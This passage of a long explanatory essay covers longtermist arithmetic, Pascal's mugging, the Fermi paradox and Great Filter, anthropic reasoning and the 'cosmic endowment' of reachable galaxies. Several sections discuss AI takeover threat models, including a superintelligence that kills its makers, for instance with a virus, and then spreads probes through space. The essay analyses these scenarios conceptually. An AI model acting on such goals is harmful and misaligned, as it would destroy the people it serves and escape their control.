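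So the argument holds only if there is reason to expect risk to fall soon and stay very low. Thorstad found the usual reasons weak. Sagan and others hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but gave few details of how. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most people in the field worry about dangers from new technology. Spreading through space protects against asteroids, but Tarsney doubts that it would protect much against superintelligence or engineered diseases.

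Thorstad set aside one further reason, that AI itself might end the period of danger. A superintelligent system in control of civilisation could manage all the other risks, as Bostrom suggested in 2014. If so, the billion-year future depends heavily on whether the first such system has good goals, and the astronomical sum is easier to defend for AI than for pandemics or asteroids. But this reason comes from a theory of what superintelligence could do, not from cosmology or the 2003 paper.

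Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney asked how low the long-run risk has to be for this view to hold, and compared two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney assumed that if everyone worked on survival for all that time, the chance would rise by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of the world's labour over the period, it would raise the chance by 2×10⁻¹⁴.

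This benefit lasts until something cancels it. A later catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the benefit has a probability e^(−rt) of still making a difference after t years. Tarsney assumed that settlers spread from Earth at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they hold grows roughly as the cube of time. He multiplied the value of the settled region at each moment by e^(−rt) and added up the results. He deliberately used cautious estimates, such as only 300 million people per star.

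The table gives the value of the extinction research as a multiple of the value of the public health programmes.

| Cancelling events per year | Humanity settles other stars | Humanity never leaves the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

On Tarsney's cautious figures, the research is the better choice if cancelling events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years with settlement, or about once in 80 million years without it. Cosmology therefore adds a premise to the case for reducing existential risk, because access to other stars makes the case work for a civilisation about ten thousand times less stable. If cancelling events happen once in 100,000 years, nearly all the value comes within the next one or two million years, so the case doesn't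 require billions of years.

Nobody knows the true rate, and Tarsney argued that this uncertainty helps the longtermist. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years. Those chances are enough to make the research worth about 47 times as much as the health programmes. The same reasoning answers part of Thorstad's objection. In Thorstad's model, even a one per cent chance of the safest future described above would make this century's risk reduction worth about 17 times what it is worth under constant risk. But as the assumed chances get smaller, the argument starts to look like a gamble on a very unlikely outcome.

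### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) named the problem with such bets and asked whether a reasoning mind would fall for a stranger who promises an absurdly large reward. A common formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. But a few symbols can describe a tower of exponents more than seven trillion levels high, so the promised reward can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

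Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance of this is one in 10 quadrillion. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet because he is committed to maximising expected value. The mugger is careful to promise only a finite reward, so Pascal can't blame the paradoxes of infinity for the result.

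Critics see the same pattern in Bostrom's calculations. The 2013 paper multiplies 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁶ lives, and the 2003 paper sets no lower limit on the probabilities that count, since "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. The usual reply, given in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, is that an argument is a Pascal's mugging only if the probability is minuscule as well as the stakes high, and that people act on small probabilities elsewhere, for example when they vote.

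The strength of this reply depends on who is acting. At a 2008 Oxford conference, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. If the risk is anywhere near that, a government or a large AI company could plausibly change it by a percentage point, which is not a tiny probability. But in Tarsney's example, a single donor's $1 million has a 2×10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference, and on some reasonable views most of its expected value depends on a combination of assumptions whose joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic views, that joint probability is closer to 10⁻⁸. One of Tarsney's reviewers suggested probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of the assumptions, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

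Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for ignoring small probabilities that avoids absurd results. But someone who ignores any chance below one in a million can still accept Bostrom's comparison between a percentage point of risk and 10 million years of delay, though they have to give up his claim that even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual colonization outweighs an effect on its timing.

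### Infinite universes

Bostrom's sums are finite, but measurements of the shape of space are consistent with an infinite universe, which would probably already contain infinitely many happy and unhappy beings. Adding 10³⁸ lives to an infinite total leaves it infinite. A theory that ranks actions by total welfare could not then rank any action above another. Bostrom developed this problem at length in his 2011 paper "Infinite Ethics."

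One response is to count only the difference an action makes. This sum is finite because the reachable universe is finite, but the response gives up the idea that what matters is how good the whole universe is. The problem also affects every theory that adds up welfare. It threatens the argument for malaria nets as much as the argument for preventing extinction, so it gives no reason to prefer speed to safety.

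Infinity can also be used to argue for prioritizing survival, since any chance that survival leads to infinitely many happy lives would outweigh every finite consideration. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad replied that the future light cone may contain only finite space, that such an argument would be an extreme case of betting on tiny probabilities, and that the theory of decisions involving infinite value is too unsettled to support practical conclusions.

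### A large stake does not pick an action

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour moved Pascal's mugging to a modern pub and used Bostrom's 2013 figures. A stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that buying a pint of beer will pay a brewery's electricity bill and so save a vaccine that humanity is about to need. The descendant gives this story a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

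In the second half of the dialogue, the stranger raises a different difficulty, which is that every action has some tiny chance of destroying humanity. Driving to one shop might cause a collision with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant replies that the other shop has bright orange packaging, which might make some future leader more aggressive. Such stories exist for every choice, and the risks they describe may not cancel out exactly. Someone who takes the stake seriously has to compare them all, with no evidence about which is more likely.

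The advice to reduce existential risk is only useful if people can tell which actions reduce it. Moravec and Aschenbrenner could both accept all of Bostrom's 2003 argument and still recommend speed. Moravec believed that growing fast was the safe course, and Aschenbrenner similarly argued that economic growth could shorten the dangerous period, even if it raised the risk in the near term.

The 2026 paper lists more than a dozen ways in which trying to pause AI could backfire. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might push research into military programmes or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, making progress more abrupt when it ends. Bostrom also allows that a call for a pause could do good even if it failed, for example by attracting money to safety research. With 10³⁸ lives at stake, a pause would be extremely valuable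 if it lowered existential risk and extremely harmful if it raised it. Finding out which it would do requires studying how companies and governments would respond and what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

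## The Fermi paradox: what an empty sky says about AI

Bostrom's count of future lives assumes that a civilisation can settle other stars if it survives. If so, it is puzzling that we see no sign of an older civilisation having done it. One explanation is that civilisations usually build a superintelligence that destroys them before they can spread. An astronomer proposed this in 2024, but people who worried about unfriendly AI had rejected the idea more than a decade earlier, because a machine that could destroy its makers ought to be visible too.

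### The Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, divided the path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills the universe into nine steps:

1. A suitable star system
2. A molecule that reproduces itself, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. Humanity's present stage
9. An explosion of colonisation

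Hanson argued backwards from the ninth step. Life on Earth moves into every place that can support it, and a civilisation expands even if only a few of its members want to leave home. Colonists would compete for matter and energy and visibly rearrange what they used, for instance by building Dyson spheres. But astronomers can explain the planets, the nearby stars and other galaxies very well as products of lifeless processes. Hanson concluded that no civilisation in view has reached the ninth step.

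The observable universe contains about 10²² stars. If each of the nine steps had a one in ten chance, one star in a billion would produce a spreading civilisation, for a total of about ten trillion. So at least one step, or several together, must be far less likely than that.

We can infer from the empty sky how large the filter must be, but not where it lies. Biologists can plausibly explain how the early steps happened, and technologists have plausible accounts of how humanity could reach the stars, but these accounts cannot all be right. If the early steps were easy, the hard part is still to come, and humanity will probably never spread. Hanson therefore thought that evidence of life elsewhere would be bad news.

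No single step has to be close to impossible. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, a paper from an astronomy symposium, illustrate this with nine biological steps that each took about 0.3 billion years on Earth but would typically take 30 billion. Each then has about a one per cent chance of happening in time. They add a one per cent chance that a star has a suitable planet, and a one per cent chance that a civilisation avoids destroying itself:

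0.01¹¹ = 10⁻²²

In this example, about one of 10²² stars would produce a civilisation that colonises its galaxy. Ten of the eleven factors are in humanity's past, and they leave about 100 civilisations at the human stage, of which 99 go on to destroy themselves. Humanity can therefore have passed nearly all of the filter and still have dismal prospects.

Hanson used an analogy to explain how a step that typically takes 30 billion years could be over in 0.3 billion. A person has one hour to open five combination locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the last three locks take an average of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time, so the times of those who succeeded are almost no guide to which of the three was hardest.

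Humans are like the people who opened all five locks, because observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded. Life seems to have begun fairly soon after the Earth cooled, but by Hanson's reasoning this is poor evidence that it starts easily. Carl Sagan had concluded from the early start that life must be very likely to arise: "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops!"

Hanson also found about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, as the model predicts for hard steps. But he noted that large complex cells appear around the time oxygen built up in the air, so a lack of oxygen may have delayed them. In 2024 Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright extended this doubt to the whole hard-steps model. They argued that changes in the Earth's environment made each stage possible in turn, and that an innovation that seems to have happened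 only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out. If they are right, less of the filter is in the past than Hanson's model suggests.

### Bostrom's hope for a dead Mars

Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find no trace of life on Mars: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." If life began independently on two planets of the same solar system, it has probably begun millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin cannot be the main barrier. Finding bacteria would be bad news, the remains of something like a trilobite would be worse, and the fossil of a backboned animal worse still, because each discovery would rule out a longer stretch of the past as the place where the barrier lies. This reasoning applies only if Martian life arose independently. Meteorites carry rock between Mars and Earth, so Martian microbes could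 share an ancestor with life on Earth.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, checked whether this conclusion follows from the rules of probability. They called the number of potentially habitable planets N, the chance that such a planet reaches the present human stage p, and the chance that a civilisation at that stage becomes visible across the universe q. The expected number of visible civilisations is then

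N × p × q

Suppose there are N planets that could support life, each with a probability p of producing a civilization at our stage, and each such civilization has a probability q of becoming visible from other stars. The expected number of visible civilizations is then N × p × q. Astronomers see none, so this number is probably not much above one. Since N is huge, p × q must be tiny. Finding life elsewhere would suggest that p is larger than people thought, which seems to mean that q must be smaller.

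The result depends on prior beliefs. Verendel and Häggström first assumed that the probabilities of the different steps were independent and that each was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Discovering primitive life then lowers the expected value of q. But this assumption gives almost no weight to very small probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵⁰, which are quite possible for the origin of life. They therefore also tried spreading belief evenly over powers of ten, down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the discovery was again bad news.

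Verendel and Häggström's third assumption was that all the steps are equally hard, because a universe may be either friendly or hostile to complexity at every level. Discovering life then raises the expected value of q, so Bostrom should hope that we find bacteria. Verendel and Häggström thought this assumption too extreme, but it shows that whether discovering life is bad news depends on treating the steps as more or less separate.

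They also took q as a guide to humanity's prospects, but it is a less reliable guide when the danger comes from AI. A civilisation becomes visible across the universe whether its descendants spread or a machine kills them all and spreads in their place. A low q is therefore evidence against humanity colonising the galaxy, and also against this kind of AI catastrophe.

If most of the filter lies ahead, it has to stop nearly every civilisation. Bostrom pointed out that a civilisation that collapsed a thousand times and then recovered could still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Some civilisations would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck, so the best candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and almost none survives. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes nuclear war, engineered germs and "superintelligent general artificial intelligence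 with destructive goals", and AI might seem to be a strong candidate.

The practical lesson of a late filter is less clear. Hanson suggested protecting ecosystems, even if that slowed growth substantially, and building refuges like Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona. Bostrom thought people would have to give up all hope of colonising the galaxy. Other civilisations have presumably thought of the precautions that come easily to humans, and if the filter is late, those precautions almost never worked.

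### Why AI makes a poor filter

Hanson's 1998 paper includes intelligent machines among the colonists. He expected that self-reproducing craft weighing less than a kilogram, with machine minds aboard, might be possible within a few centuries. Bostrom similarly expected AI to control the von Neumann probes that would settle the galaxy. An AI able to defeat its makers could presumably build such probes. It would also have a reason to launch them, according to the instrumental convergence thesis, since nearly all matter and energy lies outside its home system. All nine of Hanson's steps would then be complete, even though the AI's makers were gone.

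Katja Grace argued this in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). Suppose humanity is about to create an AI that will reorganise much of the reachable universe. No earlier civilisation in view can have done the same, or this part of the universe would already look different. The whole filter must therefore be behind humanity. Hanson made the point in a blog post that the coming disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

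Hanson's remark prompted Gregory Lewis to write *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* in 2012. Lewis noticed that two gloomy beliefs count against each other. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached the human stage without producing a spreading AI, so anyone confident of a late filter should worry less about such an AI. Someone confident that AI is the main danger should think the filter lies behind us, because otherwise other civilisations' machines would be in view. By 2014 writers on *LessWrong* had reduced the argument to the claim that either the filter is early or AI is hard.

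Lewis's post appeared on the forum as *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, and the replies suggest that few people there needed persuading. One commenter, writing as a member of the Singularity Institute's circle, replied that "none of us ever thought otherwise that I can recall". On this view, unfriendly AI makes the Fermi paradox harder to explain. Another commenter knew of no writer who had seriously argued that AI explains the empty sky, though someone else pointed to the futurist George Dvorsky and a line in Wikipedia. The people most worried about AI could have used this frightening explanation to support their case, but they rejected it because the reasoning was bad.

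The argument does not cover an AI that kills its makers and then stays at home. Commenters in the 2012 thread imagined a machine that has to keep everyone on Earth happy for as long as the sun lasts. It stimulates their brains, blows up the sun and switches itself off. Others replied that a machine trying to be as sure as possible of success would still send out probes, for example to check that the sun had gone. In any case, AI can explain the empty sky only if virtually every civilisation's AI stays at home or dies, since a single one that spread could fill the galaxy.

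### How much the empty sky changes the odds

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arose early enough and near enough for their machines to be visible by now, and that each had a one per cent chance of producing an AI that spreads. The chance that none did is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If both assumptions were true, an empty sky would be an extraordinary coincidence, so at least one of them is almost certainly wrong. But we can't tell which one from the empty sky, as a few other combinations of assumptions show.

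| Earlier civilisations | Chance that each produces a spreading AI | Chance of an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 per cent | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 per cent | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 per cent | 0.90 |

The last three rows predict the same sky, but humanity's chance of producing a spreading AI differs greatly between them. Observation limits only the product of the first and second numbers.

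The empty sky should lower someone's estimate of the danger from AI more if they thought civilisations were common. Suppose there were either 1,000 earlier civilisations or none, and that the chance of a civilisation producing a spreading AI is either one per cent or practically zero. Someone who starts out thinking all four combinations equally likely can rule out the one in which civilisations are common and AI spreads. Their probability that spreading AI is a real danger then falls from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. It falls only to 47 per cent if they were already 90 per cent sure that there were no earlier civilisations, but to 9 per cent if they were 90 per cent sure that civilisations were common.

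There are good reasons to start out thinking that civilisations may be very rare. One commenter on Lewis's post observed that it would be far less surprising if fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ planets produced intelligent life than if fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ civilisations avoided destroying themselves. The first probability could easily be that small, since the origin of life might need many molecules to come together by luck, but it is hard to think of anything that would make the second so small. An empty sky should therefore mainly strengthen the belief that life is rare, and change beliefs about technology only a little.

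Sandberg, the engineer Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018). *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that the biological uncertainties are so large that humanity may plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Looking only at the average number of civilisations obscures this possibility. Suppose that the galaxy has ten billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a civilisation on each is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 10²⁰. The average number of civilisations is five, which makes the empty sky look puzzling. But there is an even chance that the true number is practically zero, in which case an empty sky is what we should expect. The empty sky therefore doesn't require a filter in the future, and it gives almost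 no evidence about AI.

### Expansion too fast to see

Another objection in the 2012 thread was that an expanding AI's machines might arrive almost as soon as their light does. At 99.9 per cent of the speed of light, a probe from the far side of the galaxy would reach Earth only about 100 years after the light that left with it. A civilisation could detect the expansion only between building its first telescopes and creating its own superintelligence, a period the commenter put at less than 200 years. Almost nobody would therefore see an expanding AI coming, and anyone still able to observe the sky would be somewhere it had not yet reached.

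This explains why nobody sees an approaching front, but not why Earth has been left alone for so long. The galaxy has many stars billions of years older than the sun. If civilisations were common and regularly produced machines of this kind, the first would have taken over the whole galaxy long ago. Most civilisations that ever saw an empty sky would then have lived before that, much earlier than humanity. Humanity's late appearance counts against the theory, much as Bostrom and Tegmark used the Earth's late formation as evidence against frequent natural catastrophes.

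The objection is stronger for other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that an advanced civilisation could reach them. An expansion front that started a billion light years away and moved at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about a million years after its own light. That warning, though long for a civilisation, is very short compared with the age of the universe. A single galaxy can also stay empty for billions of years if civilisations are rare enough, even though the universe has many.

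Hanson and several colleagues built a model on this possibility in 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* describes the model's "grabby" civilisations as expanding at close to light speed and visibly changing the space they control. Hanson and colleagues argued that humanity appeared surprisingly early, given that small stars will burn for trillions of years and hard steps favour late arrivals. If grabby civilisations will eventually occupy everything, an early date is to be expected, because later civilisations will have nowhere to arise.

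The model weakens the argument from the empty sky. Under the model, machines that spread through space could be common in the universe as a whole, as long as they started too far away for their light to have reached us, or travel so nearly as fast as their light that few observers have time to see them before they arrive. But the model treats biological colonists, obedient machines and machines that killed their makers in the same way, so it gives no estimate of how often civilisations lose control of AI.

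### Doomsday and the self-indication assumption

The argument so far has left out the fact that humans are among the civilisations at the present stage. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from facts of this kind, and the choice of method makes an enormous difference to what the argument implies about AI.

One rule, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if one were a random member of some group of observers, such as all humans who will ever live. It leads to the doomsday argument. About 100 billion humans have been born so far. If there will be 200 billion in total, half of all humans are born this early, compared with one in 2,000 if there will be 200 trillion. An early birth is 1,000 times more likely if humanity ends soon, so someone who thought the two totals equally likely should now strongly expect the smaller one. Hanson stressed that the Great Filter argument has a different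 basis and depends much less on such assumptions.

Under the self-indication assumption, a person is more likely to exist in a world that contains more people they could be. If you wake in a hotel where a coin toss decided whether to fill one room or all 1,000, the odds are 1,000 to one that the hotel is full. Applied to the doomsday argument, the same rule makes a human population that is 1,000 times larger 1,000 times more likely, which exactly cancels the argument's shift towards an early end.

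In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* (2010), Grace explained that the self-indication assumption makes worlds with many civilisations at the human stage more probable. The early steps must be easy in such worlds, so the Great Filter must lie ahead. A spreading AI then becomes very unlikely, because it requires nearly all the filtering to have happened earlier. In the example with either 1,000 earlier civilisations or none, the assumption makes the crowded world about 1,000 times more likely than the empty one, which lowers the probability that spreading AI is a real danger from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

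Under the self-sampling assumption, the same astronomical facts can support opposite predictions about an AI explosion, depending on whether AIs belong to the group of observers from which one imagines oneself drawn. Grace concluded that if AIs count, people should strongly expect no explosion, because one would make humans improbably early among a vast number of minds. If AIs do not count, people should strongly expect an explosion, because it would bring human births to an early end.

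*SIA won't doom you* objects that the self-indication argument ignores time. People know roughly how old the galaxy is, and that affects what they should expect to see. A commenter on Lewis's post added that the self-indication assumption also strongly favours the idea that humans live in a computer simulation, since simulations could contain billions of times more people than the original world. The stars might then be part of the program, and their emptiness would show little about real civilisations.

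The grabby aliens model has the same difficulty. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Hanson and colleagues implicitly relied on self-sampling, while Olson and Ord applied the self-indication assumption in 2022. Grace thought people could raise their estimate of the future filter without settling the dispute, because the main rules imply that it is larger than they would otherwise think. But the rules give different results for AI in particular, so one rule alone does not justify lowering concern about AI a thousandfold.

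### Garrett's filter and the replies of 2026

The 2012 commenters could find hardly anyone who defended this theory, but it later appeared in an astronomy paper. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that AI develops much faster than the ability to live on several planets, so civilisations meet superintelligence while they are still confined to one. Before superintelligence arrives, AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines. Afterwards, the superintelligence might find its makers a nuisance and release a deadly virus.

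Garrett, a radio astronomer, put this into the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of civilisations in the galaxy that are sending out radio signals. It multiplies the rate at which such civilisations appear by L, the number of years each goes on transmitting. Garrett used optimistic values for the biological steps, which give

N = 0.01 × L

If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years of radio use, N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is one or two. This is consistent with radio searches having found no one. But as Garrett acknowledged, biologists often prefer probabilities many orders of magnitude smaller for the emergence of life and intelligence. With those values, the galaxy would be silent even if every civilisation lasted for a million years.

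The optimistic values also count against the theory, because they imply that a new civilisation appears about once a century. Even if the first half of the galaxy's history was too early for life, about 50 million civilisations have arisen and died out since then. If one in a million of them produced an AI that survived and spread, there would have been about 50 such AIs in this galaxy alone. The makers' short lives explain the lack of radio signals, but to explain the lack of machines, Garrett must also assume that almost every AI dies with its makers or never spreads.

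Garrett accepted that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He took the absence of such civilisations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. That inference works if nuclear war kills everyone, machines included, but not for the virus, which leaves the superintelligence intact and still able to spread.

Wilman and colleagues raised a similar objection. They agreed that superintelligence could threaten humanity within a few centuries, but called its implications for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut". Astronomers often suggest that any aliens humans meet will be machines, because machines develop quickly, think faster than brains and tolerate long journeys. Whether such machines would also destroy themselves or each other is much more speculative.

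Ivliev, an independent researcher, argued that AI makes the paradox worse. A crew needs air, food and a functioning society for thousands of years, whereas machines can hibernate, and losing many of them matters little. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5×10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. Ivliev estimated that one old civilisation with self-maintaining industry in space could fill its reachable neighbourhood with probes in about ten million years. The simplest explanation for the absence of such probes is that no such civilisation arose near enough to reach the solar system.

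But Ivliev also questioned whether spreading machines would be easy to see. They might carry archives, watch interesting planets and use very little power. A survey with the infrared telescope WISE found no obvious examples of galaxies that turn much of their starlight into waste heat. This is evidence against civilisations that build Dyson spheres around most of their galaxy's stars, but not against a few small probes in each system. Wilman and colleagues similarly thought that civilisations might learn to limit their energy use, since if human energy use grew by 2.6 per cent a year, its waste heat would directly warm the Earth by about the year 2250.

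The argument that Hanson, Grace and Lewis made applies only to an AI that uses resources on a scale astronomers can detect. The early warnings described such an AI, one that takes whatever matter and energy it can reach. Someone who proposes that AIs kill their makers and then use few resources has to explain why a machine that killed its makers for their resources would not also use the stars. Bounded goals could explain this for some machines, but nearly all of them would need such goals to account for the empty sky.

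According to Ivliev, the astronomer Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that AI might remove the wish to expand, if civilisations spread mainly for prestige or romance and leave major decisions to rational machines. Ivliev replied that a rational machine might still want backups of its knowledge far from home, and that sending probes would take almost none of its resources. To test for quiet expansion, Ivliev recommended searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits in the solar system for small, possibly inactive artefacts. Finding none would be more direct evidence against quiet expansion than another survey of distant galaxies.

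## Light cones and the cosmic endowment: the reachable universe as the stake

Hanson and Bostrom mostly wanted to know why no older civilisation had filled this galaxy. In 2013, "Eternity in Six Hours", by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, estimated what it would take to fill other galaxies too. It concluded that a civilisation could begin with the material of one small planet and a few hours of its sun's energy output. If that is right, the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, might end up with billions of galaxies. Writers on AI risk came to describe this cosmic endowment as what humanity stands to lose.

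### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox by showing that visitors could have come from millions of galaxies. They used exploratory engineering, the search for machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually copy any natural process, including intelligence and self-reproduction, and that machines will eventually do any task people can do. They expected AI and self-replicating machines within "the next few millennia", so their plan does not depend on AI arriving soon.

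Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for building a Dyson swarm around the sun starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers that throw rock into orbit, where factories turn half of it into mirrors. The mirrors then send energy back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that goes into lifting rock, and that each load takes five years to become working mirrors. On these figures, a square metre of mirror lifts enough material in five years for about 600 more, so about six rounds are enough to use up the planet. Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years.

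The swarm powers the launch of replicators that weigh 30 grams each. Armstrong and Sandberg based this figure on nature, where an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak. A few grams of material that stores data as densely as DNA could hold the replicator's AI and blueprints. Fixed magnetic launchers accelerate the replicators, but each one has to carry its own brakes, which account for nearly all the launch mass. A fission rocket that can stop 30 grams from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes.

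| Brakes | Launch mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 1.16×10⁸ | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 7.62×10⁸ | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13×10⁹ | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None; cosmic expansion slows the probe | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13×10⁹ | 24 minutes | 754 years |

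The launch times assume that the swarm devotes all its power to launching probes. The six hours in the paper's title are for the fusion design, which needs the most energy of the four. The probes' kinetic energy equals about one hour of the sun's output, but the estimate assumes that collection loses two-thirds of the sunlight and the launchers lose half of the remaining energy.

Armstrong and Sandberg warned that it is much easier to show that a machine is "compatible with known physics" than that it "could plausibly be reached". Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram replicator, so the 500-tonne case is better evidence. It uses the weight of a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, when he worked out every stage of the probe's reproduction. That payload is about 17 million times heavier, yet the longest launch takes only 11,400 years, a tiny fraction of a journey lasting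 billions of years.

The plan is more sensitive to dust. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. To expect one probe to arrive, a civilisation has to launch this many:

R = e^(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the density of dangerous specks. For the farthest galaxies, R is about 31. If space held ten times as many specks, the exponent would be ten times larger and R would be 31¹⁰, or roughly 700 trillion probes per galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg accepted that a tenfold error would make it difficult to leave the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around the Milky Way. In their formula, the same increase affects slower probes less. At half the speed of light, R would rise from less than two to about a thousand at most.

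The need to brake makes a probe's launch mass very sensitive to its speed. A fission probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light must be a million times heavier at launch than one travelling at 50 per cent. The calculation shows that energy is unlikely to prevent intergalactic travel, but it gives much less reason to think that a machine could survive for billions of years, land on an asteroid and rebuild itself.

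### How much is within reach

Tegmark (2017) estimated in *Life 3.0* that even a traveller moving at the speed of light could reach at most about ten billion galaxies. More than 98 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are already out of reach.

Each year of delay shrinks the reachable region slightly. On a map that leaves out the expansion of space, the region's edge moves inward by one light year every year, so its volume falls by about one part in six billion, or roughly two of Tegmark's ten billion galaxies. A ten-year pause in AI development would reduce the endowment by less than two billionths. This agrees with Bostrom's 2003 argument that delay matters far less than extinction.

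All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Tegmark pointed out that if it decayed, the expansion could slow and travellers could keep reaching new galaxies for as long as they lasted. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. Combined with other data, their measurements differed from a constant value by 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which survey of exploding stars they included. Physicists usually want five before they announce a discovery.

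The formula that the team fitted to its data implies, if extended far into the future, that the acceleration ends and the horizon disappears. But the formula describes the past, and the same measurements are compatible with many futures. For now, the results make the size of the reachable universe less certain without providing a new figure. If the horizon did disappear, delay would no longer put any galaxy permanently out of reach. This would weaken Ćirković's case for haste even further, but it would not change the danger from AI on Earth.

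### The sum behind 10⁵⁸ lives

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) converted the reachable universe into a number of possible lives. In an EA Forum entry, Pablo (2022) gives Bostrom's range as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, depending on how fast the probes travel. Bostrom first supposed that one star in ten has a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years. With lives of a century each and the higher number of stars, the total is

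10¹⁹ × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives

The much larger figure comes from emulations, which are computer programs that reproduce the working of a human brain. A Dyson sphere around a star like the sun, powering computers close to Landauer's limit, could perform about 10⁴⁷ operations per second. If 10²⁰ stars each shine for about 10¹⁸ seconds, they provide

10²⁰ × 10⁴⁷ × 10¹⁸ = 10⁸⁵ operations

An emulation might need 10¹⁸ operations per second. A century lasts about 3×10⁹ seconds, so one life takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, and

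10⁸⁵ / 10²⁷ = 10⁵⁸ lives

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the book, gives the same two totals, 10⁸⁵ operations and 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom regarded them as lower limits, though they depend on his assumption that no other civilisation has claimed any of the stars.

Other reasonable assumptions give very different totals. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an encyclopedia entry, uses four times as many stars but only 10⁴² operations per second for each, and arrives at about 10⁵⁴ years of life. That is 10⁵² lives of a century each, a million times fewer than Bostrom's total. More efficient ways of extracting energy could raise the total. Tegmark calculated that a Dyson sphere converts only about 0.08 per cent of the sun's mass into usable energy before the sun dies, while one around a quasar, where gas falls into a giant black hole, could convert up to 42 per cent of the gas.

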